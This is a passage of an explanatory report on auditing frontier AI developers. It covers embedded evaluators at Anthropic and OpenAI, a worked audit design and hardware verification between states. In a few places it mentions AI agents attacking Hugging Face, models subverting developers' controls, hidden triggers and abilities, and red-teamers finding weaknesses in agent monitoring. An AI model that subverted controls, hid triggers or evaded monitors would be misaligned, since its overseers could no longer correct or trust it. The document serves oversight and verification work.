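Secrets can leak from the auditor too. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models and had later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

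### Protection by contract

A contract can cover material that no enclave could process, such as a conversation with an engineer or a half-finished memo. But it protects secrets mainly through the threat of a penalty after a leak. An evaluator who has read the developer's training method can't forget it, and if a rival later used the idea, the developer might never be able to prove where the rival got it.

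Anthropic relies on contracts and restricted access to protect its secrets. According to Infobae, its agreement with METR limits the information to a small team whose work METR's other staff can't see. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic still withholds its models' architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share these details, after internal approval, when they matter enough to the assessment.

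A contract can forbid the developer from copying the auditor's secret tests or training on them. This gives honest staff a clear rule, but a developer planning to deceive the auditor would probably expect to get away with breaking it.

### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic announced its first partner, the consultancy Accenture, that month. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that such evaluators should be able to observe models during training, follow decisions about them and speak directly to employees. It adds that there are no standards yet for what evaluators may see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund the evaluators.

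The most extensive arrangement so far began in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started receiving "employee-like access". Its six members get company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits.

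METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories that the two sides defined beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what the redaction hides.

Anthropic gives evaluators three tiers of access, and only METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can also publish without approval, subject to redactions. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

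Anthropic could redact any non-public information from a separate METR report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been removed, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

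One conclusion was that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote "We redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes his reasons: the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up.

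Readers therefore have to take much of that assessment on trust. METR also depended on Anthropic for the data, which the company supplied over about 11 weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR takes no payment for its assessments, but AI companies give it access and let it use their models for free.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

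On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Apollo tests whether AI models deceive or work against their developers, and Goodfire studies what happens inside neural networks. In the announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says it will give assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. OpenAI also links the programme to the White House Accord.

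Apollo Research's arrangement with OpenAI has the most detailed published terms. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether training rewards models for subverting their developers' controls, whether tests can provoke this behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

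OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo because of security risks, technical obstacles or intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unfavourable. It also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If any other employee approaches the Apollo team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

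Apollo will publish two reports under terms quoted in the newsletter thezvi. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo can't publish anything it learned from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

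| Evaluator and company | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Like a risk assessor's, except for customer data, privileged information and architecture | No veto; redactions in predefined categories |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models subvert their developers' controls | Agreed models, periods and staff, for four months | Two reports, with redactions |
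| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints and records from that run | Findings, with redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, tests, documents and staff, for six weeks | Nothing about models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Training runs and model internals | Described only as "deep access" | Some findings; the main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

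OpenAI and Transluce intend to do about eight weeks of broader follow-up work in early 2027. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but haven't decided what it will cover.

### The dispute over "employee-like access"

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". Critics say the November terms fall far short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired, said Altman had overpromised and that the company wanted to "quietly walk back" the promise. Both comments appear in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers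 worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessors' teams. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assignment is narrower than METR had proposed. METR had also asked to investigate internal incidents. thezvi objects that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, and that OpenAI's dismissals of employees may discourage others from speaking freely. OpenAI's stated grounds for the dismissals involved sharing information during outside work on safety.

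OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time. It says assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and that its rules balance deep access, security and the independence of the assessments. Even some critics, including thezvi, think the four projects are a useful first step.

Who chooses the interviewees can matter a great deal. If 20 of 1,000 employees know about a hidden problem, interviewing 30 employees at random gives the auditor about a 46 per cent chance of reaching at least one of them, the same odds as in the earlier example of altered machines. If the company chooses the interviewees, it can reduce that chance to zero. Letting the auditor suggest names helps only if the auditor already suspects who might know.

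Anthropic's terms come much closer to employee access. However, experts told Reuters that evaluators' independence is doubtful while Anthropic and OpenAI choose who evaluates them. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established practice. He expects six people to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents.

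### What insiders can find and what they would miss

An evaluator inside the company can find problems that nobody thought to turn into a test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may appear while a company is using a model internally, long before release. Other risks depend on whether the company's monitoring covers every use of a model and how staff respond to an alarm. A zero-knowledge proof could show that a monitoring program gave a certain output, but it would not reveal that someone forgot to connect a new research system to the program.

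Short visits have already produced results. In 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. Later that year, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI, with similar results. Both companies let outsiders look for faults, whereas a cheating developer would try to hide them.

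Good access can be less useful when auditors have too little time. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having significantly worse judgement than human researchers.

A developer willing to cheat could omit incriminating runs from the records it shares, confine a secret project to a few people the evaluators never meet, or describe damaging evidence as intellectual property. By Brundage and colleagues' criteria, none of the five arrangements reaches AAL-3, the lowest level designed to address deliberate deception, because none gives evaluators both white-box access to all models and authority to examine any system. Evaluators who query a checkpoint through the developer's software also can't tell by themselves which weights produced the answers,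 though a proof or a trustworthy enclave could establish this. Wider access to staff and messages would make many of the other deceptions harder, since more employees would have to keep quiet.

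## Combining the methods in one audit

An auditor that suspects deception usually needs evidence from people inside the company as well as technical checks on the company's models. The hypothetical audit below shows how an auditor might choose among the methods.

A developer claims that its new language model succeeds less than 5 per cent of the time at a class of dangerous tasks that involve breaking into realistic copies of company networks. The auditor plans for two kinds of developer. One is an ordinary firm that would lose money if the launch were delayed and is tempted to game the test. The other has the backing of a state that can tamper with chips, hack the auditor's computers and punish employees who talk.

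### Making the claim testable

The claim sets no limit on how many times the model may try each task. If each attempt has an independent 4 per cent chance of success, the model meets the claim with one attempt per task, but with ten it would solve about a third of the tasks. The two sides therefore agree on one attempt per task, a fixed set of tools and a time limit. They also agree to switch off the safety filters, because the claim is about what the model can do.

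The auditor's experts write 6,000 tasks without showing them to the developer. Once the developer has committed to the model's weights, the auditor draws 2,000 of the tasks at random. A model with a true success rate of 5 per cent would solve about 100 of them. The auditor passes the model only if it solves 70 or fewer, because a model with a true rate of 5 per cent or more would do that less than once in a thousand audits. This strict limit can also fail honest developers, since a model with a true rate of 3 per cent would fail about 9 per cent of the time.

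The auditor also fine-tunes a copy of the model on separate practice tasks, in case the original has hidden abilities, and applies the same limit to the copy. Both must pass, so testing the copy can't make the audit easier for a bad model.

### Choosing methods for the two developers

| Step | Firm tempted to game the test | State-backed developer |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the model | Commitment to the weights and settings, and a register of all models | The same, plus a commitment to the training transcript |
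| Choose the tasks | The auditor draws them at random | The two sides draw them by coin tossing, from a pool the auditor keeps offline |
| Run the model | An enclave at a neutral cloud company | A neutral cluster that both sides guard |
| Check the training record | Documents, interviews and a search of the fine-tuning data | Re-running random segments of the transcript on the cluster |
| Search for hidden behaviour | Fine-tuning and AI-assisted questioning | The same, for longer and with several independent teams |
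| Check live answers | Signed certificates, and recomputing a random sample | Devices that fingerprint all traffic in and out of the data centre |
| Look for undeclared models | Computing accounts, suppliers' bills and interviews with randomly chosen staff | Tracking chips from the factory, power sensors and national intelligence |

A zero-knowledge proof would require less trust than an enclave, but a single break-in attempt can run to 100,000 tokens, far more than current proof systems have handled. The enclave has no such limit. A firm could afford the equipment to attack an enclave, so the auditor puts it in a guarded data centre that the firm doesn't control. This protects poorly against a state, which might pressure the data centre's staff or alter the chips before delivery.

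For the state-backed developer, the auditor uses an arrangement that Baker and colleagues describe. The auditor supplies, guards and operates the chips. The developer controls the area around them, blocks wires and radio signals, and searches people as they leave. The auditor can then trust the computation, and the developer can see that its weights stay inside.

The cluster may still need the same type of chip as the developer's, and a manufacturer loyal to the developer's state could have built a backdoor into it. Baker and colleagues suggest converting the developer's code to run on chips from the auditor's own suppliers and comparing the results. The auditor could also emulate the suspect chip in software, but an expert they interviewed estimated the overhead at around 10,000 times.

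The search for hidden behaviour also needs someone who can follow up a surprising result. A human auditor who does this learns secrets and can't forget them. An AI agent could do the work inside the cluster and have its memory wiped afterwards, but in 2025 Baker and colleagues were unsure when agents would be reliable enough.

The training transcript matters less for the firm than for a state, because the claim being checked in the firm's case is about what the model can do now. A state has the resources to train a model to fool known detection methods, and the transcript might show signs of that training.

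### Four methods compared

| | Zero-knowledge proof | Enclave | Neutral cluster | On-site team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor must trust | The cryptography and the equations | The chip makers and whoever guards the machine | The cluster's chips and the guards | That some records and staff are honest |
| What it shows | The committed model gave these answers | The approved program ran on the committed model | The same, and whether training segments can be repeated | How the company builds, uses and monitors its models |
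| Model size reachable today | 400 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active, with 1,024 tokens at a time | About 744 billion parameters | Still a proposal; the number of chips would set the limit | Any size |
| What it discloses | The architecture to the auditor; the questions to the developer | The agreed results | The agreed results, but the weights leave the developer's premises | Documents, code and conversations, under contract |
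| How anyone would notice a failure | An independently written checker rejects the proof | A rerun elsewhere gives different answers | Reruns disagree, or guards find data leaving | Records conflict, or an employee talks |

A forged attestation looks exactly like a real one, so the auditor needs evidence from another machine to detect a compromised enclave.

Anyone can check a proof again months later, but Scaramuzza and colleagues warn that a large quantum computer could break the mathematics behind some of the most compact proof systems. They recommend that the developer record which system it chose and why, so an auditor can reassess the evidence decades later.

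### Adding up the errors

For each step, the auditor can estimate the chance that the audit's conclusion is wrong because that step failed. In the illustrative figures below, only the sampling error is calculated, and the others stand in for an auditor's judgement.

| Why the conclusion could be wrong | Basic audit | With a second check on the enclave | With the two largest risks halved |
|---|---|---|---|
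| Unlucky sample of tasks | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Compromised enclave | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Missed hidden trigger | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Different model deployed | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Undeclared model | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| **Upper limit on the total** | **0.301** | **0.261** | **0.201** |

The total uses a simple rule of probability:

P(at least one failure) ≤ p_1 + p_2 + … + p_5

The sum can be too high because it counts a case twice when two things go wrong at once. If the five failures in the basic audit were independent, the true figure would be about 0.27. But the sum is a valid upper limit even if the failures are connected, and the auditor rarely knows how they are.

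Testing more tasks would be almost useless here, because even a perfect sample would lower the limit only from 0.301 to 0.300. Making both improvements in the table would lower it to 0.161, and most of what remained would come from outside the test. Baker and colleagues note that a developer determined to cheat will choose the route where it is least likely to be caught, so the auditor should usually spend any additional money on reducing the largest risk.

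The limit also depends on what the auditor wants to conclude. An undeclared model elsewhere in the company doesn't change how the tested one behaves. If the auditor reports only on the committed model, it can leave out the risks of a different deployed model and an undeclared one. The limit then falls to 0.151, but readers learn less about the company.

### Checks that fail together

The auditor can run the second check on the enclave with a different make of processor, at a site that another company guards. It recomputes a random 300 of the 2,000 recorded answers there to see whether the committed model would have written them. A developer whose model really solved 100 tasks would have to turn at least 30 successes into failures to pass. The chance that the sample includes at least one of these altered answers is about 99 per cent.

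The second check therefore fails mainly if the developer has compromised the second site as well. The chance that both sites are compromised is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A)

where A and B stand for the first and second site. If each site had a 5 per cent chance of being compromised and the two were independent, the result would be 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. But a developer that has broken into one enclave has shown that it has the equipment, the skill and the will to do it. Its chance of breaking into the other might be 20 per cent, which gives the 0.01 in the table. If the same company guarded both sites, one bribed manager might open both, and the chance could be 90 per cent. The risk would then be 0.045, so the second check would have achieved almost nothing.

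An auditor can find checks that could fail together by listing what each one depends on and looking for entries that appear more than once. A stolen signing key could forge both the test results and the certificates on live answers. The accounts of computing use and the register of models may both come from logs that the same few engineers can edit. Interviews and whistleblower programmes both fail if the people who know the secret are loyal or afraid.

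Some of the methods reinforce one another. Breaking into an enclave takes people, any of whom might reveal it. Baker and colleagues point out that interviews and whistleblower programmes can therefore expose attempts to defeat the technical checks, as well as the violation those attempts are meant to hide.

### Verification between states

Rival states may find no cloud company or chip maker that both trust. Arms-control experts faced a similar problem with nuclear warheads. An inspector wants to confirm that an object marked for dismantling is a real warhead, but its owner can't let the inspector learn the design. Neither side can trust a measuring instrument supplied by the other, because the owner could rig it to approve a dummy and the inspector could rig it to secretly record the design.

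One solution is an information barrier, an instrument that measures inside a sealed box and shows only a green or red light. Both sides study its plans, and the owner builds several copies. The inspector picks one at random to use and takes others apart to look for tampering.

Physicists have also devised a warhead test that doesn't need to record the warhead's design. Suppose that when the owner fires neutrons through a real warhead, 300 of them reach a certain detector. The owner secretly sets that detector to start at 700, so it ends at 1,000. The owner sets every other detector so that it also ends at 1,000 for a real warhead, and the inspector therefore learns nothing about the design from the readings.

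To prevent the owner from choosing starting numbers that suit a dummy, the inspector has the owner prepare two sets of detectors, then decides at random which set goes behind the object and which behind a reference warhead, such as one taken from a deployed missile. A set that suits a dummy has an even chance of ending up behind the reference warhead and giving the wrong total. As in a zero-knowledge proof, repeating the random choice makes cheating harder to hide. After ten rounds with fresh detectors, a cheating owner has about one chance in a thousand of escaping detection.

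AI models are harder to control than warheads in one respect: anyone who has the weights can copy them within minutes. Proposals for AI agreements therefore focus on chips, which are bulky and expensive, and on the data entering and leaving the buildings that house them.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device for the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. The device hashes all the data that pass through it and sends only the hashes to the inspectors. A passive glass splitter gives the data centre's owner a copy of the signal sent to the inspectors, so the owner can check that nothing else leaks out. The two sides produce any random numbers the device needs by coin tossing. Each side can therefore check the other's processors without trusting them.

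Inspectors later pick some hashes at random, and the owner must supply the matching data to a protected facility that reruns the computation. If 0.1 per cent of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one.

Rerunning a model doesn't reproduce its text exactly, so an owner could hide information in the small variations that inspectors have to tolerate. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the leak at 0.1 bits per token. In the worst case, the owner could smuggle a one-terabyte model out of a data centre with 200,000 chips in less than three days. Software that makes the computation exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage. The researchers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, but nobody has tested the design in practice yet. The design also relies on guards to make sure that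 the data centre has no other link to the outside.

Such a device would be one of several layers. The six sources of evidence that Baker and colleagues propose would compensate for one another's failures, but some are much closer to ready than others. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start soonest, and a large project has many people who could provide information. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. They warn that this protection will weaken as AI takes over engineering work. Most of the technical problems they list were receiving little or no attention in early 2025.

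*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly estimates that many agreements could probably be verified even at short notice, given enough political will and some cooperation from the monitored countries. But it finds that most methods need years of research first, and that work on mutually trusted data centres has to start early.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that those a treaty would need most are the least mature. One example is a tamper-resistant counter inside each chip that records how much computation the chip has done. Ansari cites an estimate that such features would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough, or five and a half to eight years in all. Such controls are practical because chip manufacturing is concentrated in a few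 companies, but that concentration may be ending. Existing software has recognised AI training from power use and network traffic with 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work.

Ansari argues that states shouldn't wait for tamper-proof hardware. Nuclear inspectors rely on seals and cameras that reveal tampering, and he considers this the right standard for AI too. Baker and colleagues say nuclear inspectors have often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies, so a treaty body would probably need those agencies' help.

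### Cost, delay and intrusion

Cost is a reasonable objection to the worked audit. If each task takes $300 worth of an expert's time, writing 6,000 of them costs $1.8 million. Six developers could share one set of tasks if they all committed to their models first, and each would then pay $300,000.

Audits between states would cost much more. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million insecure AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. This is one reason they are interested in external sensors and cable taps, which inspectors could add to existing chips. One sensor per rack would be cheaper than one per chip but less accurate. The researchers would also limit monitoring to computing clusters with thousands of advanced chips.

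An audit can delay a launch, and a rival may release a better model in the meantime. To shorten the delay, the auditor can write the tasks beforehand and do much of the remaining work in parallel. If running the tasks takes one week, interviews two and the search for hidden behaviour three, doing them in parallel cuts the audit from six weeks to three. The slowest work, such as studying how a company makes decisions, can continue between launches. The auditor may still find something suspicious on the last day, so the two sides should agree in advance who decides whether the launch goes ahead.

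The hardest objection to answer is that these audits are intrusive. Strict limits on what leaves an enclave or a cluster protect the weights, but inspectors still learn where the chips are and how the company uses them. Reuel and colleagues warn that hardware built to monitor the largest AI projects could also help someone spy on individuals who use such hardware legitimately. Devices that can switch off chips increase the potential harm. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. They also advise against developing better lie detectors for interviews because the potential for abuse is too great.

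Publishing the methods carries a risk too. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that research on verification could guide evaders. Keeping everything secret would prevent outsiders from finding flaws and give the developer less reason to trust the equipment. Baker and colleagues think the best compromise may be to publish some checks for scrutiny and keep others confidential.

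Whether the intrusion is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the model is. A few weeks of inspection seems a modest burden for a model that might help criminals break into hospitals, but it would be hard to justify for one that writes product descriptions.

### A conclusion the auditor could sign

Suppose the firm's model solves 52 of the 2,000 tasks and the fine-tuned copy solves 66. The second site confirms all 300 answers it recomputes, and the other checks find nothing wrong. The auditor could then sign this statement:

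> On tasks of the agreed kind, with the agreed tools and one attempt per task, the committed model succeeds less than 5 per cent of the time. If its true success rate were 5 per cent or more, its probability of passing this test would have been below 0.001. The audit tested for deliberate deception by a commercial developer, but not by a state. The conclusion assumes that (1) the developer did not see the tasks before it committed to the model; (2) the 6,000 tasks fairly represent the kind described in the agreement; (3) the developer did not compromise both test sites, and the program the sites ran scored the answers correctly; (4) fine-tuning brought out most of the model's ability at these tasks; (5) the model has no hidden trigger that the search missed; and (6) the public service uses the committed weights and the listed settings and tools. The search for triggers lasted three weeks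 and could not have ruled out a long random string. Checks on live answers supported the sixth assumption on the dates given. The conclusion does not cover the developer's other models. It lapses after six months, or earlier if the developer retrains the model or gives it new tools, or if someone publishes a practical attack on the hardware used.

The expiry clause follows Brundage and colleagues' advice that findings should lapse when their assumptions fail. They also recommend letting the company correct factual errors but not influence the conclusion. The auditor can publish a shortened report and send the full one to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators.

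The statement gives a probability only for the sampling error. Adding that the whole audit has at most a 26 per cent chance of being wrong would present guesses as a measurement. The auditor can instead report which assumptions worry it most, which here would be those about the hidden trigger and the completeness of the register of models.

For the state-backed developer, the auditor would have to report who guarded the neutral cluster and who supplied its chips. The auditor should also state that a developer with a state's resources could probably have planted a trigger that the search would miss. A government reading the report might then restrict who can use the model, even though it passed the audit.
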